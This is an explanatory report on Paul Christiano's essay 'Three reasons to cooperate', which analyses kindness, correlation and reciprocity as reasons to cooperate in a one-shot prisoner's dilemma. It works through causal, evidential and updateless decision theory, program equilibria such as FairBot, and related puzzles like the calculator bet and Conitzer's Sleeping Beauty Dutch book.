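# Paul Christiano's "Three Reasons to Cooperate": kindness, correlation and reciprocity in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

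## The one-shot game and the decision theories applied to it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People who play repeatedly with the same partner have an obvious reason to cooperate, because the partner can punish a defection in the next round. In "Three reasons to cooperate", the American computer scientist Paul Christiano asks whether any reason remains when two strangers play once and never meet again. The copy of the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where decision theory has long been discussed, is dated 24 December 2022.

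Christiano gives three reasons to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The first is kindness, since a player may not want the other to come to harm. The second is correlation. People who think alike tend to decide alike, so one player's cooperation is a sign that the other is cooperating too. The third is reciprocity. The other player may be trying to predict the choice, and may cooperate only with someone who looks likely to cooperate in return. Christiano suspects that correlation and reciprocity are usually weak on their own, and expects most of the incentive to cooperate to come from how the three reasons interact.

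### The wormhole game

In Christiano's version of the game, one civilisation sees another through a wormhole. The two have never met, and after that day they will be too far apart to meet again. Each side sends one person to play. Cooperating adds a 1% risk of death for the player who does it, while defecting adds no risk for that player but a 2% risk of death for the other.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
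|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 1% | about 3% |
| **The player defects** | 0% | 2% |

(The 3% is rounded from 2.98%, the combined risk if the two risks are independent.) Whatever the stranger does, defecting lowers the player's own risk by about one percentage point. That is the whole case for defection. But if both players defect, each faces a 2% risk, when each would have faced 1% if both had cooperated.

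The usual ways around the dilemma are unavailable because the two sides never meet again. Neither can repay a defection later, and neither has a reputation to keep up with the other. Christiano also leaves out commitments made in advance, though he thinks the incentives to make them are important. Two civilisations that foresaw such games might do well to bind themselves beforehand.

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma if cooperating carries a 1% risk for the cooperator and defecting puts a risk of X% on the other player, as long as X is more than 1. Defecting saves a player about one percentage point of risk whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Christiano thinks it fairly safe to say that a player should cooperate once X is large enough, unless that player wants the other dead. The remaining question is how large X has to be. He keeps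 X at 2 throughout, which makes the arithmetic easy and sets a fairly demanding test.

### Playing against an exact copy

Whether the case for defection is sound depends on how a player should reason about someone else's choice when they cannot causally affect it. The main decision theories disagree most clearly when the other player is an exact copy. Suppose someone duplicates a player, puts the two in identical rooms with identical information, and has them play the wormhole game. Each cares only about its own survival, and their thinking is deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same choice. Then both will cooperate or both will defect, which rules out the two cells in the table where one cooperates and the other defects.

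An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Neither copy's choice can affect the other's, so a CDT agent uses the same probability *p* that its copy cooperates whichever act it is considering. Cooperating then carries a risk of roughly 1% + 2% × (1 − *p*), and defecting a risk of 2% × (1 − *p*). The risk from defecting is one percentage point lower for every value of *p*, so both copies defect and each faces a 2% risk.

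Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, using probabilities conditional on taking that act. If the agent cooperates, its copy has cooperated too, and the risk is 1%. If it defects, the copy has also defected, and the risk is 2%. So an EDT agent cooperates. It treats its choice as evidence of what the copy does in the other room, without assuming that the choice affects the copy.

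A defender of CDT can point out that a friend who could see into both rooms would recommend defecting, whatever the copy was doing. The EDT agent can fairly reply that a CDT agent may overestimate the risk of cooperating. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that the copy will defect puts that risk at nearly 3%, but no player in that position who cooperates will ever face it, because the setup makes it impossible to cooperate while the copy defects.

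The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT is an irrational policy of "managing the news", meaning acting to receive good signs instead of to bring about good results. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with this charge but not with Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave behind a smaller sum in plain view. EDT recommends leaving the smaller sum, but so do several rival theories, so the recommendation cannot show what is wrong with EDT in particular. Much the same applies to cooperating with one's copy, where the choice also matches something it does not cause.

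Christiano was arguing for EDT well before the 2022 essay. *EDT vs CDT 2* (Christiano 2018), a post on his blog The Sideways View, addresses an argument against EDT that he considered important, which is that EDT can require an agent to condition on an impossible event. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both occurring divided by the probability of the act. If an agent is already certain that it will not defect, it gives defection a probability of zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. This problem is mild in the wormhole game because Christiano's players start out unsure what they will do.

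Updateless decision theory (UDT), as Christiano uses the name, is EDT except that the agent evaluates its acts using prior probabilities, without first updating on what it has observed. This makes no difference when two copies are in identical rooms, but it matters when they see different things. For example, a coin could decide which copy chooses first, with the other seeing that choice before making its own. An EDT agent that chooses second and sees that its copy has cooperated already knows what the copy did, so it compares a 1% risk if it cooperates with no risk if it defects, and it defects. The first copy can predict this, so it defects too, and each ends up with a 2% risk.

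A UDT agent instead follows the plan that would have looked best before the coin landed, when it could have ended up choosing first or second. If the plan is to cooperate when first and to answer cooperation with cooperation when second, each copy faces a 1% risk. If the plan is to cooperate when first but defect when second, one copy faces about 3% and the other nothing, an average of 1.5%. No other plan does better than 1.5%. So the UDT agent cooperates even when it chooses second and has already seen the other copy cooperate, accepting a 1% risk that it could avoid entirely by defecting.

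abramdemski and JoshuaFox, in *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, give the motive for such a theory as dynamic inconsistency: an agent's wishes at one time conflict with its wishes at another. The EDT agent in the coin game is a case in point. Before the toss it would like its later self to return cooperation. Once it is sitting in the later seat, it would not.

### Two questions instead of one scale

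In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast, Christiano said he prefers to classify CDT, EDT and UDT by two questions rather than as three successive steps away from common sense. (The producers moved this part of the conversation to an outtake because they found it "too confusing and confused" for the main recording.) The first question is whether an agent should count only what its act causes, or also what the act is evidence for. The second is whether it should update on its observations before choosing. CDT and EDT both update, but CDT counts only what the act causes, while EDT also counts what it is evidence for. UDT, in his sense, is evidential and does not update. Christiano places Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded LessWrong, in the remaining category, as someone whose view is causal but who accepts updatelessness.

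Christiano sees a real disagreement between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory, one in which nearly everyone is rather uncertain. CDT is the majority view among philosophers, though not by an overwhelming margin. He guesses, without polling data, that most people stopped in the street would cooperate with a twin, though again not by a large margin.

Christiano thinks the disagreement over updating is largely about what decision theory is for. Someone designing a machine wants to know which way of making decisions will turn out well once it is built in. For that purpose, he says, even causal decision theorists should not recommend building a CDT agent, because building one has bad consequences. A philosopher may instead be asking what makes a single act right in the agent's actual situation. The two can give different answers without contradicting each other. In the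 coin game, both can agree that it is better to be the sort of agent who returns cooperation, and still disagree about whether returning it is "rational" when the agent has to choose.

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* goes further, removing updatelessness from decision theory and treating it as a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. Schmied holds that the practical recommendations stay exactly the same. The proposal helps clarify Christiano's setup, which excludes commitments that players make before the game. A UDT agent behaves as if it had made such a commitment, but it takes no step beforehand, so the exclusion does not rule out UDT.

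Christiano thinks the dispute is only partly about words. He considers a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once the traveller is at the cash machine, the danger is past and paying looks like pure loss. But Christiano is open to the idea that a traveller who seems to be at the machine may exist only in the driver's reasoning, in which case the rescue still depends on the choice. Whether anyone could be in that position is a question of fact.

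He also drew two practical lessons, both of which have counterparts in the later essay. The first is close to reciprocity. He suggested that, as a first approximation, people should weigh what would have happened if others had expected them to act as they do. For instance, someone tempted to pass on a secret should consider that a person known to pass on secrets would never have heard it. The second lesson was to be somewhat nicer to people with different values, because each could have been in the other's place.

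### Hofstadter's letter and Yudkowsky's paperclips

The idea that similarity between players gives them a reason to cooperate was in print long before LessWrong existed. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints a June 1983 *Scientific American* column about a letter sent to twenty friends. Each friend was to choose once, alone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would be played against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

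Hofstadter thought the friends should cooperate, and he argued by analogy with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if the dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player will reach it. Then either all cooperate or all defect, and every player prefers that all cooperate. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on it, and so on without end. He meant the conclusion to hold even if the other players' answers were already on the table in sealed envelopes.

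Fourteen of the twenty defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Even the cooperators gave the theory little support. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal, a concern for reputation that the wormhole game removes. The most instructive answer came from a defector, Scott Buresh, who noticed an inclination to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed the others were similar, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. Buresh then treated that number as fixed and defected, much as a CDT agent would.

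The result is strong evidence against superrationality as a forecast of what clever people will do. But the number of cooperators isn't enough to work out how strongly the friends' choices were correlated, meaning how much more likely one was to cooperate given that another did. Christiano cares about that correlation. He keeps Hofstadter's mechanism but drops the all-or-nothing conclusion, so a slight resemblance between two players gives them a slight reason to cooperate.

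Christiano's essay links to *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which argues that the standard story is not a true prisoner's dilemma because people cannot pretend to care nothing for a fellow prisoner or a stranger in the next room. Most would rather see both sides cooperate than profit from the stranger's loss. Yudkowsky therefore replaces the stranger with a paperclip maximiser, an agent from another dimension that wants only paperclips and feels neither pleasure nor pain. Both sides need the same substance, which humanity would use to cure a fatal disease. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only the humans defect, they save three billion people and the maximiser gets nothing. If only the maximiser defects, it gets three paperclips and nobody is saved. Giving up a billion lives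 for two paperclips seems outrageous, but both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky did not say which choice was right, and pointed this out when a reader took the essay as a case for defecting.

By this standard the wormhole game is not quite a true prisoner's dilemma, because its table lists risks of death but not how much each player minds the other dying. The economist Robin Hanson remarked in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay that the entries in a payoff matrix should already include everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate. On that reading, a wormhole player who cares enough about the stranger is not in a dilemma, because cooperating is better by that player's own values whatever the stranger does. Correlation and reciprocity are the more surprising part of Christiano's argument, and would give an EDT agent a reason to cooperate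 even with something whose survival meant nothing to it.

### How far Christiano trusts the argument

Christiano describes the essay as an informal account of his best guesses, based on very rough analysis. He would not trust the conclusions to be correct or robust, and he sees "a good chance" that the basic picture is completely wrong. Some of the factors it depends on, such as how often decisions line up across the universe, seem to him almost impossible to assess. The ideas have had a minor effect on his attitude to some odd philosophical questions. He thinks a much more careful analysis of the basic situation is feasible, and he would feel far more comfortable if one came to similar conclusions.

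## Kindness, correlation and reciprocity taken one at a time

Christiano gives each of the three reasons a number so that a player can weigh it against the downside of cooperating. In the wormhole game, that downside is a fixed 1% risk of death for anyone who cooperates.

### Kindness

K is how much a player values the other's survival relative to their own. Cooperating spares the other player a 2% risk, which is worth 2% × K to the player. This exceeds the 1% risk the player accepts by cooperating when K is above 0.5. If defecting instead puts a risk of X% on the other player, the threshold is 1/X. At X = 10, a player needs to value the stranger's life only a tenth as much as their own, while at X = 1.25 they need to value it 0.8 times as much.

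Christiano calls kindness the most boring reason to cooperate. It can come from sympathy, but a player might instead care mainly about what a survivor goes on to do, or about the people a death would hurt, and might think that the stranger's survival would do nearly as much good as their own. Kindness is a reason to cooperate under any decision theory. Cooperating causes the stranger's risk to fall, so even a CDT agent will cooperate if its K is above 0.5.

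### Correlation

Now suppose the player doesn't care about the stranger. C is the probability that the stranger cooperates given that the player cooperates, minus the probability that the stranger cooperates given that the player defects. Cooperating adds 1% to the player's risk, but the expected risk from the stranger is 2% × C lower given that the player cooperates than given that the player defects. So an EDT agent cooperates if C is above 0.5, or above 1/X in general. Against an exact copy, C is 1. If a player thinks the stranger is 60% likely to cooperate if the player cooperates and 50% likely if the player defects, C is 0.1, and the expected risk from the stranger is only 0.2% lower, which is too little to justify adding 1%.

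Two strangers from different civilisations might be correlated because they face the same odd problem. Each has left everyday life to spend a day deciding how nice to be to an alien, and some of what shapes one decision probably shapes the other. In *Three reasons to cooperate*, Christiano says C is probably not zero but could well be extremely small. What a player already knows may screen off much of the correlation. Someone who has watched a hundred other people play the game has a fair idea of how minds respond to it, and their own choice adds only one more case. (Christiano expects the effective correlation to be larger for a UDT agent.)

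Screening off can also leave two players with different values of C, even if neither has made a mistake. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a circle of three people, Alice, Bob and Carol. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, and has a two-in-three chance of learning beforehand whether that person paid. (Someone picked at random has to go first, and gets a random message instead.) Alice is on Bob's right, so Bob has probably seen what she did, in which case his own choice gives him little further evidence about hers. But Alice hasn't seen what Bob did, so she has a reason to send money to Carol, on her right, because doing so is evidence that Bob will send money to her.

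More fundamentally, C may not have a correct value. A player's estimate of C depends on two predictions, one for if they cooperate and one for if they defect. They make only one choice, so only one prediction can be tested. Two careful reasoners could agree about everything that observation or mathematics can settle and still give C different values. Suppose Alice decides against a cooperative move because she expects Bob to respond badly, while Bob believes he would have responded well. Because she never makes the move, neither finds out who was right, and they could keep missing the same opportunity.

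One partial reply is that people use the same habits of thought for both predictions, before they know which one they will be able to check. Success with the predictions they can check gives some reason to trust the others. This is why few people would dispute a high value of C for a near-copy. The reply helps much less with an alien seen through a wormhole, since no one has a record of similar cases to learn from. An EDT agent can still act on its own probabilities, but it may have no way to show another agent that its value of C is right.

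### Reciprocity

A stranger who thinks quite differently from a player might still understand the player well enough to predict their choice. If the stranger cooperates only with people they predict will cooperate, the player's choice is evidence about the prediction, and so about what the stranger does. R is the resulting difference in the probability that the stranger cooperates. After introducing R, Christiano narrows C to the correlation that comes directly from similarity.

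He describes such a policy as a kind of "logical tit for tat". In a repeated game, a tit-for-tat player copies what the partner did in the previous round. The wormhole game has no previous round, but it has a chain of predictions, in which one player predicts what the other will do, the other predicts what the first will do, and so on. If the actual game is like one more entry in that chain, cooperating because one predicts that the other player will cooperate is much like copying a partner's previous move.

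Christiano finds it more convincing to think of reciprocity as a trade. Someone offers a toaster for a dollar because they expect to get the dollar if they have that policy and not otherwise. Two players who cannot talk can attempt the same kind of exchange by predicting each other, though this is less reliable.

For an EDT agent, the strength of this incentive depends on how good the predictions are. A CDT agent responds only if the other player predicts by running a simulation and the agent might be that simulation. For example, suppose the stranger runs one perfect simulation of the player and copies its choice. A CDT agent that thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the original has an even chance of causing the stranger to cooperate, which spares the original a 2% risk. It also has an even chance of being the original, in which case cooperating exposes it to a 1% risk. So it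 cooperates, as long as it would care about the original's survival even if it were the simulation. If the stranger instead predicts from general knowledge of psychology, the CDT agent doesn't have this reason to cooperate.

### Adding the three together

Christiano adds the three numbers and concludes that a player should cooperate if K + C + R is above 0.5, or above 1/X in general. A player whose kindness is below the threshold should therefore still cooperate if correlation or reciprocity makes up the difference. Christiano calls the formula a simplification, because the player should also follow a reciprocity-like policy, and each policy would then depend on predictions about the other policy.

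The sum also leaves out a smaller downside. If one player's cooperation makes the other more likely to cooperate, it also makes the other more likely to bear the 1% risk of cooperating. A player with some kindness should count that added risk. This correction is this report's own derivation from the payoffs and does not appear in the essay.

Take R as zero, and compare cooperating with defecting. The player's own risk rises by 1% and falls by 2% × C. The other player's risk falls by 2% but rises by 1% × C. Weighting the other player's risk by K, cooperating is better when

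K + C − CK/2 > 0.5.

For example, let K be 0.3 and C be 0.2. The simple sum is exactly 0.5, which implies that the player should be indifferent, but the exact test gives 0.47, so the player should defect. Cooperating raises the player's risk by 0.6 percentage points and lowers the stranger's by 1.8, which the player values at only 0.54. With the same K, cooperating is worthwhile only if C is above about 0.235.

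For other values of X, the test is K + C − CK/X > 1/X, and with reciprocity included, C + R replaces C. At X = 2, the correction CK/X is never more than about 0.03 for a player at the simple threshold. This is much smaller than the uncertainty about C, so it changes the answer only in close cases. Christiano does include this kind of correction when he discusses games with very many players.

### Programs that read each other's code

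No one knows how well two strangers could predict each other through a wormhole, but one computer program can sometimes predict another exactly. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one switches to another program, the other's program defects. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the 2026 podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space in one of the programs would be enough to break this arrangement.

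In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without being identical. They noted that Hofstadter's appeal to similar minds was controversial, and made the stronger assumption that each player has some ability to predict the other. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

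Two FairBots might seem doomed to go round in circles, each waiting to prove something about the other. In fact they cooperate, by a proof that Vladimir Slepnev first found. It uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument has three steps:

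1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If P is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. The system can prove this just by examining FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

The result also holds for two FairBots written in different programming languages. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

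For this to work, FairBot has to look for a proof of cooperation. Oesterheld pointed out in the interview that the logic doesn't depend on which outcome is good. If each program instead defected if it found a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, then by the same argument both would defect.

Strictly, FairBot is not a practical program, because no procedure can always decide whether a proof exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) addresses this with a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only proofs of limited length. According to its acknowledgements, Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced the decision to look for one.

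A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) describes a simple remedy he first proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates unconditionally, and the programs above it copy that choice. The chain has about 1/ε links on average, or about 100 when ε is 1%, which Filan thought a wasteful use of computing time.

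In Christiano's formula, this program has an R of 1 − ε, because it always cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and cooperates with one that always defects only with probability ε. In the wormhole game, a player with no kindness and no direct correlation should cooperate with it if R is above 0.5, so ε must be below 0.5. Oesterheld uses different payoffs, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one and raises the other's by three. The threshold for R is then one third, which matches his result that ε can be as high as two thirds.

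Oesterheld also proved that the proof-based programs cooperate with the simulation-based ones. This is encouraging for strangers, who cannot agree on a method beforehand.

Both kinds of program also cooperate with one that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste. An unconditional cooperator's choice doesn't depend on anyone else's, so R is zero, and a player without kindness does better by defecting. They designed PrudentBot to exploit such opponents while still cooperating with FairBot and itself. Oesterheld is less sure that defecting is always wise. An opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that simulates how the player treats an unconditional cooperator and then rewards cooperation. A program that seems to be facing the unconditional cooperator might be inside that simulation.

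People have no source code for a stranger to read. In the interview, Oesterheld contrasted programs with a person's "vague model" of how someone else's brain works. He and Filan saw the results about proofs as a somewhat metaphorical model of agents with good beliefs about each other. The results show that reciprocity can support cooperation in a one-shot game, but they give no estimate of R for two people.

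### Similarity and prediction

A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether reciprocity was just a kind of correlation. The commenter suggested that people may be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for much the same reasons, in which case being kind would, in a sense, already be a prediction about other people.

Christiano replied that "similarity" would have been a better word than "correlation". Alice and Bob may decide alike because similar processes produced them or because they run similar algorithms. Their decisions may also be correlated because Alice has built a model of Bob and is more likely to cooperate if he does. Christiano thinks similarity and modelling are the two most important ways for people's decisions to be correlated, though not the only ones, and that neither is a special case of the other. As for the ancestors, he saw no reason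 why meeting kind people should in itself make someone kind. If people learned to be kind in the situations where they predicted kindness from others, he would call that reciprocity.

The distinction matters in practice because different facts would change C and R. Learning that the stranger had a similar upbringing would raise C, even if the stranger knew nothing about the player. R would rise if the player learned that a stranger inclined to reciprocate had studied them closely. Finnveden makes the same distinction and sets prediction aside to study similarity alone.

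Another commenter thought Christiano underestimated how well people predict each other. The commenter said they could predict which friends would cooperate in situations like a prisoner's dilemma, partly because people tend to be honest about how they reason when asked. Christiano was more sceptical. He argued that cooperation depends on how much the other player's estimate would change with one's current choice, and that this estimate also reflects past behaviour and experience with similar people. He thought R was pretty clearly far below 1 for an EDT agent. He was less sure about a UDT agent, and said that a value above 0.5 was "not crazy".

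A prediction can be accurate and still give a player no reason to cooperate. Suppose someone cooperates 95% of the time, and a friend who knows this always predicts cooperation. The friend is right 95% of the time but also predicts cooperation when the person is about to defect, so R is zero. The commenter's success with friends is therefore weak evidence for a high R. Friends also have a shared past and expect to meet again, and the wormhole game rules out both.

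### Reputation and integrity

Most people behave well towards strangers partly because others may find out. Christiano examined this in an older post, *Integrity for consequentialists*. It advises people who judge actions by their consequences to pretend that choosing an action causes everyone to know they are the kind of person who chooses it. His advice about secrets in the 80,000 Hours interview applies the same idea.

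People form expectations of each other from past dealings, reputation, experience with similar people, abstract reasoning, and signs of character in how someone talks and behaves. Christiano argues that nearly all of these give a person some reason to act with integrity. Together they account for everything others expect, so pretending that one's choice informs everyone else, though it really doesn't, should lead to roughly the same decisions as weighing each source separately.

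The wormhole game removes past dealings and reputation, but experience with similar people and reasoning about how the player decides may remain, and both are relevant to C and R. In this game, Christiano's rule amounts to assuming that the stranger is a perfect predictor. Even then, the rule favours cooperating only if the stranger would act on the prediction or the player is kind enough to cooperate anyway.

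The post also considers a case much like this one, in which no one will ever learn what a person did and no one knows anything about them. Christiano thinks such cases are a poor guide to ordinary life. If the chance of being caught falls from 50% to 5%, those who catch someone may treat the offence as about ten times stronger evidence of character, which roughly cancels the lower chance. On this view, the incentive to behave well stays fairly strong until detection is almost impossible. A weak case for cooperating through the wormhole therefore does not justify cheating whenever discovery seems unlikely.

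In a comment six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the post, though he was less confident about everything in the area. He had changed his mind about retaliation. In the post, he was willing to harm people who wronged him because they expected no consequences, even if the harm did no direct good. He was now mostly unwilling to do this unless the other person had agreed to the penalty beforehand, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

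## How reasoning without updating strengthens the correlation

What a player already knows can remove the correlation between two strangers' choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people everywhere lean the same way in the wormhole game, but nobody knows which way. Either every player cooperates with probability 0.9 or every player does so with probability 0.1, and both cases are equally likely. Given the shared leaning, players choose independently.

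If a player who has seen no one else play cooperates, that choice is evidence about the shared leaning. It raises the chance that the leaning is 0.9 from 50% to 90%, so the chance that the stranger cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the player defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. C is the difference, 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so even a player with no kindness should cooperate.

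If the player first watches one other person choose, C drops to about 0.39, whichever way that person chose. After the player watches two people make the same choice, C is about 0.08, and with enough observations it falls to zero. An EDT agent that would have cooperated before watching anyone defects after watching a single person.

A UDT agent reasons from the prior. It asks how likely the stranger would be to cooperate if an agent like itself, having seen all this, would cooperate, and how likely if that agent would defect. The answers are still 0.82 and 0.18, as long as a choice made after watching is as good a sign of the shared leaning as one made before. So the UDT agent cooperates, even if it has watched ninety out of a hundred people defect and cooperating seems to add a percentage point of risk for no benefit.

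Christiano thinks this difference between EDT and UDT agents may be large. He recommends UDT to altruistic agents in particular, because altruists who update can count the same evidence twice, and because updating often amounts to changing what one cares about, which altruists have less reason to do.

### The calculator bet

Christiano imagines an agent who gives a mathematical statement X a 50% chance of being true. The agent checks X on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the calculator shows "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if X is false. The bet is worth taking only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure of X. The agent seems entitled to be 99% sure, so it should refuse.

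An EDT agent accepts the bet under four assumptions:

1. It has impartial values, so it cares about the total money that all its copies win.
2. The universe is big enough to contain many copies of the agent facing this same decision. Call their number N.
3. It treats uncertainty about mathematics in the same way as uncertainty about anything else.
4. It updates on its observations first, and only then compares the results of betting and not betting.

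The agent's choice goes together with the choice of every copy that saw "true", and the number of those copies depends on X.

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that see "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
| Total result if they all bet | +$0.99N | −$10N |
| Probability after updating | 99% | 1% |
| Prior probability | 50% | 50% |

With the updated probabilities, betting is worth 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about +$0.88N, so the agent accepts. It would accept any bet that someone about 99.99% sure would accept. The agent refuses if it uses the prior probabilities, because betting is then worth about −$4.5N.

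The first sum counts the calculator's answer twice. The answer raises the probability of X from 50% to 99%, and it is counted again in the number of copies, since 99 times as many copies see "true" when X is true. An impartial EDT agent has to count the copies, because EDT adds up the results for everyone whose choice is correlated with its own. Christiano therefore drops the update and leaves the probability of X at 50%. He thinks the usual arguments for updating are about which bets to take, so they constrain the odds that come out of an EDT calculation but give no reason to put updated beliefs into it.

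An agent that cares only about its own winnings avoids the problem. It has no reason to count copies, so after updating it calculates an expected value of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 and refuses.

### Copies that saw something else

One commenter thought the mistake was to ignore the copies that saw "false". Suppose that someone offers those copies the mirror-image bet, against X, and that their choices are also correlated with the agent's. Then if they all accept, 0.99N copies win and 0.01N lose whether or not X is true. The total is −$9.01N, so the agent refuses even after updating. But if only one group gets an offer, the other copies have nothing to accept or refuse, and the double counting returns.

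Counting copies with different information can also cause the trouble. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes such a case. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. Sleeping Beauty is a character in philosophical puzzles. Experimenters wake her on different days and wipe her memory in between.

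In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin lands on grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin landed on opposite.

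| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet | −24 (one offer) | +18 (two offers) |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first bet gains 1 on average, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and the second coin landed on opposite in two of them. If she treats her choice as evidence that she would do the same in a black room, she values the second bet at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = +4. An EDT agent therefore accepts it in either room and is certain to lose 2. A CDT agent ignores the other room, expects a payout of 22 for a price of 24, and declines. A UDT agent also declines, because a policy of accepting the second bet loses 3 on average under the prior.

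According to Conitzer, the problem is a biased sample. Waking in a white room rules out the black-then-grey sequence, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money. An EDT agent could avoid the loss by insisting that its white-room choices are no evidence about its black-room choices, but Conitzer finds this unreasonable. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left should also expect her to be kind to people on her right.

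The case doesn't depend on memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, who are in rooms of different colours and bet from a shared account, and they lose in the same way. Conitzer considers this a serious problem for EDT, but someone who already accepts EDT can take it as a reason to stop updating.

*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026) argues that EDT agents also go wrong when they update on proofs. Take two mathematical statements, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, and let X be the claim that both are true. Half of an agent's copies try to prove the first statement and half try to prove the second, and they succeed whenever their statement is true. An agent that has proved the first statement should give X a 50% chance. But if X is true, the copies working on the second statement will also succeed and bet, so twice as many copies bet when X is true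 as when it is false. The agent is therefore willing to risk $2 to win $1. With one copy in each half, the pair's expected loss from betting this way, calculated before either attempts a proof, is 50 cents.

A commenter noticed that this is Conitzer's twins case with proofs instead of rooms, and that measurements of two cosmological constants would also work. The result depends on whom the agent counts as correlated with itself. If it treats its choice as evidence only about what others who proved the same statement do, it bets at even odds and loses nothing on average. So counting more copies removes the double counting in the calculator bet but creates it here. An agent that reasons from its prior gets all three cases right whichever copies it counts.

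Finnveden thinks the argument against updating on proofs is somewhat weaker than the one against updating on observations, partly because another example against the latter does not apply to proofs. In that example, an agent that cares only about how much a charity receives can buy a $10 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to create 1,000 copies of itself that don't yet know the result. If it updates towards worlds with more copies in its position, it puts its chance of having won at 91% and values the ticket at $91. But buying the ticket loses the charity $9 on average. One reply was that the example shows what is wrong with managing the news, which is a problem for EDT in general, and that updating in the calculator bet is not obviously a mistake.

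### Caring about worlds that did not happen

Christiano's other argument uses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box contains $1,000. A very accurate predictor puts $10,000 in the big box if it expects the player to leave the small box whatever the player sees in the big one, and otherwise puts nothing in it. If the player sees that the big box is empty, CDT and EDT both recommend taking the $1,000, because the player already knows what is in the big box. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy usually find $10,000.

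Christiano at first attributed much of the dispute over updating to different aims for decision theory, but he later came to see it as mostly a matter of preferences. He compares the player to a creature whose goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy and happiness. The creature isn't irrational if it stops working on the art on Tuesday, even though on Monday it would have prevented the change if it could.

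Christiano thinks ordinary selfishness involves a similar change. Suppose at 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. He doesn't care which Paul stubs his toe, the one who hears the bell or the one who doesn't. Once he hears the bell, he would much rather it be the Paul who doesn't hear it. This could just mean that he has learned which Paul is real, so he changes the example. Someone copies him at 7 and sends the two Pauls to different cities, and the bell rings in only one city. Before the copying, he knows both Pauls will exist and cares about both, but after the bell each cares mainly about himself.

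A selfish player who sees the empty box has changed in the same way. They used to care about all possible versions of themselves, weighted by probability, but have stopped caring about those who see a full box. On this account, being updateless mostly means continuing to care about worlds one has ruled out.

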